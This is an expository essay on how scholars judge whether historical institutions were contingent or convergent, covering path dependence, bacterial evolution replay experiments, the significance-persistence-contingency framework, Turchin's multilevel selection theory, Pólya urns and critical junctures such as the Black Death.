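# Measuring whether historical institutional outcomes were contingent or convergent

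## What contingency and convergence mean, and how they can be measured

Historians, economists and political scientists disagree about the extent to which institutions had to turn out roughly as they did. An outcome is *convergent* if many different starting points and sequences of events would have led to it. It is *contingent* if it probably would not have occurred, or would not have lasted, had some particular earlier event gone differently. The distinction matters both for understanding the past and for trying to shape the future. Trying to steer the long-run effects of transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) makes sense only if some of those effects are not yet determined.

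The state is the usual candidate for convergence. *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states* gives the anthropologists' minimal definition of a state as a socially stratified society under a bureaucracy, with at least four levels of settlement. A *primary* state is one that formed locally, through interaction among non-state neighbours, with no older state to copy. Several states formed this way. *Spread of the cycles* dates the first complex states to about 7,000 years ago. According to *Refining the Maritime Foundations of Andean Civilization*, civilisation arose in several valleys of the Peruvian coast in the third millennium BC, around monumental sites such as Caral. Caral may or may not have been a state, but its people could not have borrowed the idea from Mesopotamia. Nothing comparable happened in that period on the same coast south of about 12 degrees latitude,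 so the claim that states converge can only be about what tends to happen under suitable conditions.

The United States Constitution looks more contingent than the emergence of states in general, which no small group of people could have prevented. In February 1788 the Massachusetts convention ratified the Constitution by 187 votes to 168, so ten delegates changing sides would have defeated it there. But after a defeat, the states might have called a second convention and adopted a similar document, or they might have formed separate confederacies. An outcome tends to look more contingent when it is described in more detail. The Constitution's exact text, with its equal representation in the Senate, seems more contingent than the general idea of a written federal constitution, which in turn seems more contingent than government of some kind.

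### Institutions and counterfactuals

In *Institutions* (1991), the economist Douglass North defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic, and social interaction". He included formal rules such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal constraints such as taboos, customs and codes of conduct. Similarly, an *institution* here is a lasting set of rules, enforced formally or by custom, that shapes how people in a society act. This definition includes slavery, marriage and parliamentary government but excludes battles and inventions, although these may change which institutions survive.

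A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened had some event gone differently, and every claim of contingency contains one. Some can be settled by arithmetic, such as the claim that Massachusetts would have voted no had ten delegates switched. It is much harder to establish that there would then have been no federal Constitution, because that depends on how thousands of people would have reacted to a situation they never faced.

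Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, identified eight distinct uses of "contingency", including chance, free will, path dependence, unpredictability and the plain dependence of one thing on another, and concluded that the term does more harm than good. Scholars often mix several of these meanings in a single work. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, offers a clearer definition that treats contingency as a matter of degree. The more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent it is, and the less sensitive, the more necessary. On this definition, there need be no sharp line between contingent and convergent outcomes, and a claim of contingency is incomplete unless it specifies what the outcome depended on. For example, the same institution might have survived any change of ruler but been impossible without a particular crop.

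### Why contingency is neither randomness nor persistence

Contingency does not require chance, although many people assume it does. *Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016), a study of how historians explain scientific change, shows why. Determinism means that any state of the world is compatible with only one state at a later time. If each possible history is drawn as a line running from left to right, no line forks in a deterministic world, but lines that start almost together can still end far apart, and lines that start far apart can draw together. In an indeterministic world the lines do fork, and the branches may then rejoin or keep separating. In either world, history is contingent if the lines spread apart and convergent if they draw together.

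Bouterse uses the example of the attempt to assassinate Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. Saying that there was an attempt leaves open whether the archduke survived. The First World War was contingent on the outcome of the attempt if it would not have happened in the histories where he survived, but not if it would have happened in those histories too. Neither answer requires a view on whether the universe is deterministic.

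The reverse error is to infer that an outcome was accidental because many accidents preceded it. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes two properties that are often confused. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened before, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run pattern of outcomes does. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse. In one of Page's examples, eligible men in early Stuart England took turns in elected office. Who held a seat in a given year depended on who had held it already, but over time each man served about equally often whatever the order. The settlement of the American West may have worked similarly. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where settlers had gone in the previous three years, but Page suggests that people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even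 without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill.

*Path dependence* is a process in which early events change which later outcomes are likely, even after the original causes of those events are gone. Showing that last year influenced this year is not enough to establish it. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* similarly reserves the term for processes in which early conditions continue to matter, and separates these from processes in which only recent history matters. Early events can change the likelihood of later outcomes without determining them. For example, common-law courts give weight to precedent but sometimes overturn it, so early decisions make some later decisions more likely but not certain.

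*Persistence*, meaning how long a state of affairs lasts once it exists, is yet another property. States have lasted for thousands of years, and if the argument from separate continents is right, they would have appeared anyway. A coup that succeeded by luck is contingent, but the regime it puts in place may fall within a month. Moynihan (2026), in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, borrows from physics the notion of an absorbing state, which a system can enter but never leave, and gives the extinction of a species as the example. Extinction is permanent, but its permanence is no evidence about whether the species had to go extinct. Similarly, an institution's age shows that something sustains it, but is no evidence about whether its founders were needed.

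### One run of history

All of this would be easy to test if someone could restart the world in 1780 a few hundred times and count the constitutions. History ran once. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018), in *Parallels and promising directions*, put the difficulty in terms that biologists use: nobody can work out the relative roles of adaptation, chance and historical accident from a single trajectory, such as the evolution of life on Earth, whereas replicate histories allow researchers to pull the three apart. They think the same three factors operate in the history of institutions, where the replicates are missing. (How much a single observation can ever prove is itself in dispute.)

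Biologists do have replicates, and their experiments show how to measure contingency properly. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life to see whether anything like today's living world would return, and lamented that nobody could do it. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes how experimenters have done it on a small scale. The best-known experiment began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from one cell line and each given the same limited supply of glucose. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive.

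After more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations had evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness (reproductive success relative to the ancestor). Many of the helpful mutations fell in the same genes across populations, though rarely at the same spot within a gene. Half the populations had also evolved much higher mutation rates. Here too, whether the outcomes were convergent depends on how finely we describe them. The populations converged in fitness, partly converged in which genes mutated, and mostly diverged in the exact mutations.

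After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the growth medium all along. The other eleven did not. The cause could have been a single very rare mutation that might have occurred in any population at any time, or the ability could have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. Blount and co-workers tested the two explanations by reviving samples from 16 points in the population's past and letting evolution run again, thousands of times. Citrate feeding re-evolved only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change had made it possible. Some of the mutations that made it possible seem to have been adaptations to a different food, acetate, which the bacteria themselves produce from glucose. The historian's equivalent would be to rerun American politics from 1765, 1770, 1775 and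 so on, and find the date after which the reruns started to produce a federal constitution.

Another kind of experiment tests whether populations that already differ become alike in a shared environment. Blount and colleagues describe one in which researchers took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to a different sugar, maltose. Their fitness on maltose varied widely at first but had largely converged within 1,000 generations.

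In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022) measured the separate effects of chance, history and adaptation. They took four wild strains of *E. coli*, whose long separation they called deep history. From each strain they made three variants by adding a single known mutation, which they called shallow history. The four strains and their 12 variants served as 16 founders. They started three identical populations from each founder in each of four food environments, 192 in all, and ran them for 2,000 generations. Identical populations in the same food can come to differ only by chance, so the spread among them measures chance. The spread between founders measures history, and the average gain in fitness measures adaptation.

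Chance had a small effect that was statistically undetectable with one exception. Deep history had a large effect, contributing more to final fitness than adaptation did in two of the four environments, partly because the founders started with unequal fitness. When Smith and colleagues analyzed the change in fitness instead, adaptation dominated, though history still had a significant effect. These results illustrate Bouterse's point, since the bacteria's evolution was hardly random but its outcome still depended on their history.

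Results from other experiments vary. *Beyond Fixation* reports that replicate populations under the same selection regime reached closely matching genetic states even though their founders were not identical, and presents this as strong evidence against a dominant role for history. Selection in that experiment acted on variation already present in the population, so adaptation did not have to wait for the right mutation. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* finds both striking repetition and frequent dependence of one mutation on another in the same experiment. Across the 51 studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, closely related populations often evolved in repeatable ways, but repeatability was lower among populations that had been separated for longer and in more different environments.

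None of these figures carries over to human institutions. Blount and colleagues note that natural selection, the force that makes evolution repeat itself, has no clear analogue in human history. War and economic competition may have a similar effect on societies, and much of the dispute over convergence is about how strong that effect is. The standard of evidence does carry over. Measuring contingency requires several runs that share a starting point, or several starting points under shared conditions, and preferably both.

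Students of institutions have four substitutes for a rerun:

- They compare separate societies, as Opie and Atkinson did in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (2025), placing 868 cultures on a family tree of languages to test whether grain farming came before the state or after it.
- They compare matched cases, meaning societies that were alike in most respects but lived under different institutions.
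- They look for chance events that did the work of an experimenter. A *natural experiment* is a historical situation in which chance or an outside force assigned different conditions to otherwise similar cases.
- They reason through counterfactuals, using the documentary record to argue about what the people involved would have done next.

Each substitute relies on an assumption that the bacteriologist's experiment satisfies by design. For instance, separate societies may have traded or fought, in which case they are not independent runs. Computer simulation can make the assumptions explicit. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) presents a model of Afro-Eurasian states from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE in which a user can move a military or agricultural advance to another place or date and see what changes. But this is a rerun of the model, so the results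 are only as informative about the world as the model's rules are accurate.

Reasoned counterfactuals also require deciding which alternatives to allow. Bouterse counts an alternative as historically possible if it is consistent with the historical description combined with background knowledge. Under this rule, Caesar could have stayed on the north bank of the Rubicon, unless the description already includes his crossing. He could not have worn a watch, because although that breaks no law of physics, it contradicts what historians know about ancient Rome. Even with this rule, two historians who agree on every documented fact can still disagree about which alternatives were possible, and about how different a result must be to count as a different outcome.

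### The significance, persistence, contingency framework

Suppose the evidence does yield some idea of what would have happened otherwise. There is then a further question of how much the difference was worth. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to calculate it. They take a feature of the world, which could be an institution, and an event that may have helped bring it about. Let V be the total value the feature contributes, given the event, and T the length of time it lasts. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened without it. Then:

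- Significance: Sig = ΔV / ΔT
- Persistence: Per = T
- Contingency: Con = ΔT / T

Multiplying the three terms cancels ΔT and T, leaving ΔV, the change in value due to the event. Con is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event made no difference to how long the feature lasted.

The example MacAskill and colleagues give has four periods, with the feature worth more in each one than in the last.

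| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the feature is present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Present without the event? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Present with the event? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With the event, the feature lasts four periods, so Per = 4. The event accounts for two of those periods, so Con = 2/4 = 1/2. Those two periods contribute 1 + 8 = 9, an average of 9/2, so Sig = 9/2. The product is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, the same as adding the contributions of periods 1 and 4 directly.

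MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* uses the framework informally, and contingency can appear inverted there. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, a reader's summary of the book, explains contingency by asking what share of the feature's duration would have happened anyway. That share is 1 − Con. In the table, both values are one half, which hides the difference.

Under the formula, an outcome can be very persistent but barely contingent. For example, if a reform lasts a thousand years, but without a particular campaigner it would have come fifty years later and ended at the same date, its persistence (Per) is 1,000 years and its contingency (Con) is 50/1,000, or 0.05. The campaigner deserves credit for only fifty years of the reform, though that may be a great deal of good.

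These definitions work best when an event mainly makes something last longer, and badly when it changes how good or bad the thing is without changing how long it lasts. For example, a court ruling might make a prison system far more humane without changing its lifespan, in which case ΔT is zero and Sig requires dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues sketch an alternative that avoids this problem. Significance becomes the average value per period given the event, Sig′ = V / T, persistence stays the same, and contingency becomes the share of total value that depends on the event, Con′ = ΔV / V. In the four-period example, V is 15 with the event and 6 without it, so Sig′ = 15/4, Per′ = 4 and Con′ = 9/15, or 3/5, and the product is again 9. They acknowledge that Con′ is harder to estimate, because it combines every way in which the event could have mattered. The two versions agree whenever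 the feature has a fixed value per period that the event does not change.

For uncertain outcomes, the framework replaces V and T with their expected values, EV and ET, which are averages weighted by probability. Then Sig = ΔEV / ΔET, Per = ET and Con = ΔET / ET, and their product is the change in expected value. MacAskill and colleagues warn that estimating contingency separately in each scenario and taking the average does not give the same Con. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, an institution lasts 100 years with the event and never exists without it, so its contingency is 1. In the other, it lasts 1,000 years either way, so its contingency is 0. The average is 1/2. But the event raises the expected duration only from 500 years to 550, so the correct Con is 50/550, or about 0.09. Averaging would overstate the event's importance more than fivefold, because the event makes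 no difference in the scenario where the institution lasts longest.

MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a heuristic. They think even rough estimates can help when the events being compared differ in value by many orders of magnitude. That seems right, but ΔT and ΔV are hard to estimate because each is the difference between a world we can observe and one we cannot. Suppose an institution lasted 200 years after some founding event, and let p be the probability that it would have arisen anyway and lasted just as long. Con is then 1 − p. A historian who puts p at 0.9 gets a contingency of 0.1, and a historian who puts it at 0.2 gets 0.8. They can agree on the institution's dates, its value per year and the algebra, and still differ eightfold about how much the event mattered. The formula makes clear that their disagreement is about p, but it provides no way to estimate p.

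## The case that institutions converge

The most developed case for convergence comes from Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history. He helped found *cliodynamics*, which builds mathematical models of history and tests them on large comparative datasets. In *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin (2025) asks why 99.9 percent of people now live in large societies organised as states, when 10,000 years ago people lived in small groups of foragers. His answer is *cultural multilevel selection*. Societies compete, and those whose institutions sustain cooperation among large numbers of people tend to outlast the rest, so those institutions spread regardless of who first devised them.

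Currie, Campenni and colleagues (2021), in *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, list three ways an institution can spread. A society that has it may conquer or absorb its neighbours, other societies may copy it, or people may move to a society that has it. Turchin emphasises war most. When he and his colleagues tested rival theories on Seshat, a databank of past polities (independent political units of any size, from villages to empires), war came out as the strongest driver of social complexity. But the same logic would apply equally to firms or AI developers competing for customers.

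*Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* (Richerson and Boyd, 2001) describes institutional evolution as a "competitive ratchet". Farmers get more food from each unit of land than foragers do, so farmers come to outnumber foragers. Between two societies that farm equally well, the better organised tends to win. Population then grows to match the food supply, which makes going back painful. Richerson and Boyd think farming was impossible in the last ice age, when the climate was dry and wildly variable. Once the climate settled, about 11,500 years ago, farming and complex organisation became possible and, in the long run, "compulsory". The ratchet sometimes slips, as in Europe's Dark Ages, but that decline reversed within a few hundred years.

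### When an institution spreads

The theory also includes competition within societies, because an institution that helps a society may hurt powerful people inside it. Turchin, in *Multilevel Selection II*, gives the example of a duke who would rather keep his province's taxes than send them to the king. If most dukes secede, the king cannot coerce them all and the kingdom breaks up. But large kingdoms tend to beat small ones in war. Whether states grow or fragment depends on which pressure is stronger at the time. What is now France unified and fragmented several times. The Carolingian empire broke into kingdoms, then duchies, then counties, and the Capetian kings later reunited France almost castle by castle.

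So an institution spreads only if selection between societies outweighs selection against it within them. *Warfare and the Evolution of Social Complexity*, an earlier statement of the theory, takes the condition from the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology. In simplified form, a cooperative trait becomes more common if

B × V(between) > C × V(within)

Here B is how much the trait helps a group against other groups, and C is how much it disadvantages individuals relative to others in their own group. V(between) measures how much groups differ from one another in the trait, and V(within) measures how much people in the same group differ. If every society already has the same institutions, V(between) is zero, and competition between societies cannot favor one institution over another.

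An invented example shows how fast this could work. Suppose an institution raises a polity's chance of surviving a century from 80 to 85 percent, and the survivors refill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. If ten of 100 polities have the institution at the start, an average of 8.5 of those ten survive the century, along with 72 of the other 90. The institution's share rises to 8.5 / 80.5, or 10.6 percent. Each further century multiplies the ratio of polities with the institution to polities without it by 85/80. The second row of the table shows the effect of an advantage of only one percentage point.

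| Share of polities with the institution | Start | 20 centuries | 50 centuries | 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival 85% with it, 80% without | 10% | 27% | 70% | 98% |
| Survival 81% with it, 80% without | 10% | 12% | 17% | 28% |

The table leaves out polities that survive but lose the institution through internal revolt or neglect. Suppose 3 percent of the surviving polities that have the institution lose it this way each century. With the five-point advantage, the share of polities with the institution then levels off at about 49 percent instead of approaching 100. If the loss is more than about 6 percent a century, the institution declines from the start, even though it helps every polity that keeps it.

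The table also starts with ten polities, but a new institution may start with one. If a single polity among many invents it, and a randomly chosen survivor fills each empty place, the institution eventually dies out about 73 percent of the time because its few early holders have bad luck. If ten polities invent it independently, the chance that at least one line survives is about 96 percent. Selection makes an outcome convergent only if the institution is invented repeatedly or its first holders happen to survive.

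### Other routes to the same institutions

One reason to expect repeated invention is *functional need*, meaning that large populations cannot manage without certain arrangements, such as records and officials. Currie and colleagues cite an argument that as a polity expands, its leader can no longer do every job in person, but a deputy with full powers is a potential rival. The leader therefore gives each subordinate control of one thing, such as land, taxes or troops, which is the beginning of a bureaucracy.

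*Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) turns this into quantitative predictions. As farming intensifies and people live closer together, they deal with more people than they can know personally, so rules have to replace personal knowledge. The model predicts that a polity's territory grows as the 5/6 power of its population and its social complexity as the 1/6 power, so a millionfold increase in population should go with only a tenfold increase in complexity. Data on hundreds of polities support both predictions.

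In a later passage quoted in *Bye-Bye, Baby!*, Richerson and Boyd compare the process to plants colonising bare rock, where lichen makes soil for grass and grass makes soil for shrubs. In the same way, they argue, simple societies change their surroundings until more complex ones become necessary. But societies do not always develop the institutions they need. Currie and colleagues note that many shrank because they never developed the institutions to control a larger area.

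Geography may determine where and when the need arises. Richerson and Boyd cite Jared Diamond's argument in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia developed fastest because of its size and shape. A larger population produces more innovations, and crops spread more easily from east to west, within similar climates, than from north to south. Local plants mattered too. The Near East was unusually rich in large-seeded grasses, while California, with a similar climate, had none by the same criterion and took up intensive plant use very late. By Richerson and Boyd's count, people invented farming independently at least seven times and the state perhaps ten times. If Diamond is right, these outcomes depended on which plants grew where rather than on particular people.

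Ian Morris extends the argument to values in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He holds that the way people obtain energy limits what kinds of society can work, and that their values adjust to fit. Foragers, who own little and move often, tend to reject hierarchy. Farming societies need disciplined labour and tend to accept kings, inherited rank and the authority of men over women. Fossil-fuel societies need mobile, educated workers and tend to favour political and sexual equality. Competition is again part of his explanation, since societies whose values suit their energy source do better than those whose values don't. However, his three categories are so broad that two farming societies could differ greatly without contradicting him.

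Institutions can also become alike through imitation. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three pressures that make organisations in the same field similar: governments and powerful partners impose common rules, organisations unsure what to do copy ones that seem successful, and professionals with the same training bring the same practices wherever they work. One of their examples is late nineteenth-century Japan, which modelled its navy on Britain's and its courts on France's. DiMaggio and Powell stress that these pressures can make organisations more alike without making them more efficient. On this point their account differs from Turchin's, although Turchin and Gavrilets (2021), in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, count "selective imitation" among the mechanisms of cultural multilevel selection.

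Copying is easier between similar societies. Currie and colleagues treated the United States as the source of modern democracy and measured how closely the languages of other Indo-European-speaking countries are related to English. Countries with more closely related languages tended to adopt lasting competitive elections earlier. The relationship was stronger for the date a country last adopted them than for the date it first did, which suggests that cultural distance affects whether a borrowed institution survives as well as whether a country borrows it. They call the result preliminary, and it covers only one language family.

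These explanations predict different things about societies that have never been in contact. Functional need and energy use predict that such societies will invent similar institutions independently once they reach a similar size or adopt a similar energy source. Geography predicts independent invention only in places with suitable plants and animals, followed by spread along easy routes from there. Imitation predicts only spread, so isolated societies should stay different. Competition by itself also predicts only spread, since it preserves useful institutions but doesn't create them. Worldwide adoption of an institution is therefore weak evidence that it was bound to appear. If it was invented once and then copied everywhere, its existence may have depended on the society that invented it.

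### Whether selection is strong enough to erase accidents

Selection may be too weak or too slow to make institutions converge. In the table, even a five-point survival advantage takes 5,000 years, most of the time that states have existed, to bring an institution from 10 to 70 percent. With a one-point advantage, accidents would dominate for more than 5,000 years. Imitation can be much faster, but societies may imitate what is prestigious rather than what works.

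Selection also cannot favor one institution over another that works equally well. Currie and colleagues point out that several stable arrangements may be possible, some better than others, and a society can settle into any of them. Richerson and Boyd accept that the parallels between societies are loose and that no two followed the same path. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, find that adapting to a common environment makes cultures more alike, but that differences in ancestral diversity dating from prehistory still keep them different.

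Turchin ranks the rise of states with the appearance of multicellular life as a major evolutionary transition. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that the comparison fails because societies, unlike organisms, typically do not reproduce as whole units. This objection weakens the analogy more than the basic mechanism of selection. The survival illustration requires only that some polities last longer than others and that their institutions replace those of the polities that fail.

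Turchin argues that populations can behave regularly even when individuals are unpredictable. This answers a more basic doubt, held by many historians, that history must be unpredictable because people are. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole follows the laws of thermodynamics. Similarly, he writes in *Human unpredictability is overrated* that it is very hard to say who will die by suicide tomorrow, but the number of Americans who will do so in a year is predictable within a small margin.

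The historian Bret Devereaux objects in *Fireside Friday* (acoup.blog, 2021) that such models have to treat people as interchangeable, like molecules, though they are not. One person can order a million others to march on Moscow. A country's suicide count is predictable because it adds up many separate acts, none of which affects the total much. A king's decision to go to war isn't averaged out this way within his own kingdom, but across hundreds of kingdoms and thousands of years, the good and bad decisions may still roughly cancel. The gas analogy is therefore much better support for the claim that large states would have arisen somewhere than for the claim that France would have.

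In *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics*, Turchin says that societies are chaotic in the mathematical sense, so a small act can have large effects and precise long-range forecasts are impossible. But he expects the broad pattern to persist. If a peak of political violence is coming, "there will be a peak in one form or another", though people's actions can bring it forward, delay it or change its height.

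### What the view predicts

If competition drives convergence, large states should appear where competition is fiercest and societies differ most. Turchin argues that for much of history this meant the frontiers between steppe nomads and settled farmers. *Toward Cliodynamics* (Turchin, 2011) counts 65 empires before 1800 that covered more than a million square kilometres, over 90 percent of them in or beside the dry belt from the Sahara to the Gobi. But the belt is enormous and borders much of the Old World's early farmland, so many empires would have been near it anyway. The Inca empire is harder to explain this way because it was far from any steppe. *Toward a New Universal History?* (Scheidel, 2026), a largely sympathetic review of Turchin's book, says that pointing to llamas does little to explain it.

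Simulations test the idea more closely. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) models war and the spread of military technology across Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The model explained two-thirds of the variation in where large societies arose, but only 16 percent without the spread of military technology. Scheidel points out that Bennett's later model of the same period also does well without any role for individual leaders. But to match the record, Bennett had to add several regional advances in farming and warfare that he calls contingent. So even a successful simulation may show only that states converge given certain inventions at certain places and times.

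Several findings would count against the convergence view:

- Large, dense populations that lasted for centuries without officials or records of any kind would undermine the argument from functional need.
- If isolated societies of similar size, facing similar competition, had consistently built very different institutions, then selection would be weaker than Turchin thinks.
- An institution that clearly weakened its society but stayed common for thousands of years of intense warfare would be hard to explain by selection between societies.
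- If removing one founder or one battle usually prevented an institution for good, rather than delaying it or moving it next door, the outcome would be contingent by definition.

Supporters of the theory can explain away all of these if they judge institutions by results. If "better institutions" just means the institutions of whichever society survived, no evidence could show that better institutions ever lose. Turchin's own standard in *Toward Cliodynamics* rules this out. He wants rival theories to make opposite predictions about a fact that nobody has yet looked up, and historians to then check the archives. To test selection between societies this way, researchers would have to say which of two rival polities had the stronger institutions before finding out which one survived.

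## The case that institutions are contingent

On the contingent view, an institution can also survive because everyone has already adapted to it, whereas Turchin's theory expects competition to weed out institutions that serve their societies badly. Each year of use makes an institution harder to replace, so one that gained an early lead by luck may keep it even if a rival would have worked as well or better. Economists call this self-reinforcement *increasing returns*, meaning that the more people adopt an option, the more the next person gains by adopting it.

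The political scientist Paul Pierson argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that increasing returns are common in politics. Under increasing returns, societies that start from similar conditions can end up with very different institutions, and minor events can have consequences that are almost impossible to reverse.

### The Pólya urn

Pierson illustrates the idea with a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times.

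The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Likewise, after 100 draws every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely. In any single run, the share of red settles down because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, but it can settle at any level from 0 to 1.

The early draws largely determine that level. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, and the expected final share of red is 2/3, compared with 1/3 if the first ball is blue. At the hundredth draw, drawing red rather than blue raises the expected share by only about one percentage point.

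| Draw | Difference it makes to the expected final share of red |
|---|---|
| 1st | 33 percentage points |
| 10th | 8 points |
| 100th | 1 point |
| 1,000th | 0.1 points |

The draws in a single run are statistically indistinguishable from tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. If red ends up with 70 percent of the balls, a historian who saw only that run could not tell whether red had an advantage all along or gained one by luck.

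The urn's outcome is contingent partly because the colours start in equal numbers. If the urn starts with 90 reds and 10 blues under the same rule, the final share of red usually lands within about six percentage points of 90 percent. Increasing returns therefore make an institution contingent only if the rival options start close enough together for luck to matter.

Both colours keep being drawn from this urn, but with stronger reinforcement only one does in the long run. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, then with two reds and one blue the chance of red is 4/5 instead of 2/3. That is more than red's share of the urn, so the share tends to grow, and from some point on every draw is the same colour. The first colour drawn wins about 88 percent of the time. In *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, Kattuman and Lewis (2007) similarly vary the strength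 of feedback in an urn to work out when a firm's small lead in market share will turn into dominance.

### From technologies to institutions

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur showed how ordinary choices could produce the same result. He imagined two new technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer who arrive in random order. One type prefers A and the other prefers B, but both technologies improve as more people adopt them. If A gets far enough ahead, its improvements outweigh the second type's preference for B, and from then on everyone buys A.

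For example, suppose each buyer's preference is worth ten units and each earlier purchase of a technology adds one unit to its value. Once one technology leads by 11 purchases, all later buyers choose it. Reaching that lead takes 121 purchases on average. If the technologies instead become more expensive with use, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, buyers switch to the less-used one and the market stays divided.

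The economist Paul David made path dependence famous in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Arthur traced increasing returns to four conditions: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, benefits from doing what others do, and the wish to choose the option that looks likely to win. North argued that all four apply to institutions. People also adapt to bad institutions. North observed that where the rules reward piracy, people invest in the skills it requires.

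Pierson adds that people in power can rewrite the rules to stay there, a source of reinforcement that markets mostly lack. To show how long political organisations last, he cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. This is good evidence of persistence, but it does little to show whether the outcomes were contingent.

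### Critical junctures

A *critical juncture* is a short period when an unusually wide range of lasting outcomes is possible. The political scientist James Mahoney describes it as a point when people choose one of several options, after which returning to the others becomes progressively harder. In his work on Central America, he argues that a region's long-run development can depend on such choices.

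These choices differ from the accidents in Arthur's model. Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. A dog running into the road could determine which side most drivers choose, and the rest would then follow. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, point out that much of Europe came to drive on the right in a different way. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's armies carried the French practice across the continent. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which the decisions of powerful people are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome.

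The obvious danger is hindsight. If a historian starts from a major change and looks backwards for its origin, some dramatic decision will nearly always turn up. Capoccia and Kelemen suggest several precautions:

- Researchers should name the institution in question, because a crisis that remakes a country's parties may leave its constitution untouched.
- They should document the options that people considered and rejected at the time, and what would plausibly have followed from each.
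- They should include near misses, in which change was possible but the old order survived. Capoccia's own study of Europe between the wars includes democracies that survived a crisis as well as democracies that collapsed.

Capoccia and Kelemen also propose a score for how critical a juncture was. One part is larger when the juncture raises the probability of the outcome a lot and leaves it high. If P₀ is the lowest probability just before or during the juncture and P₁ is the probability after it, this part equals (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁). A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.33 on this part, and one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores only 0.05. The other part increases with how long the juncture's effects last relative to the juncture itself. They do not expect historians to calculate these scores, since nobody can observe the probabilities, but the formula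 shows what two historians disagree about when each claims to have found the decisive moment.

Scholars disagree about whether critical junctures must be contingent. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Introduction*, an overview of this research, report that Mahoney, Capoccia and Kelemen define them as contingent, while many others think earlier conditions often shape what happens at a juncture. The second usage seems safer, because if critical junctures are contingent by definition, calling a period a critical juncture assumes the contingency that the historian was supposed to show.

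### One shock, opposite effects

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, best known for linking the death rates of colonial settlers to later institutions, argue that the same shock can have different effects where institutions already differ. Cantoni and Yuchtman (2025), in *Acemoglu, Johnson, and Robinson*, call these "historically contingent causal effects" and consider them central to the three economists' work on colonialism, Atlantic trade and the French Revolution.

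The Black Death is a standard example. It killed 40 percent of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352, according to *Pandemics and cities*, but left the land intact, so labour became scarce. In western Europe, as the political scientist Rogowski recounts, wages rose, rents fell and the remnants of serfdom disappeared, while in eastern Europe lords forced peasants into serfdom.

*Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of serfdom in the Baltics, describes the dispute over this contrast. In 1970 Evsey Domar attributed eastern serfdom to the shortage of labour. Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that western Europe had lost a similar share of its people, yet coercion there had declined. Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky offered a resolution in 2011. Scarcity makes each worker more valuable to a lord, which gives the lord more reason to use force, but it also raises the wage a runaway can earn elsewhere.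 Which effect is stronger depends on whether workers can get away.

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the plague turned small differences between eastern and western Europe into large ones. Before the plague, eastern lords were somewhat better organised and eastern towns somewhat weaker. Bosshart and Dittmar, in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, test for such a split by comparing otherwise similar cities along historic borders. After the plague, construction and manufacturing in the East fell by a third relative to their earlier trend and to the West. Cities in the West, but not the East, also gained institutions of local self-government.

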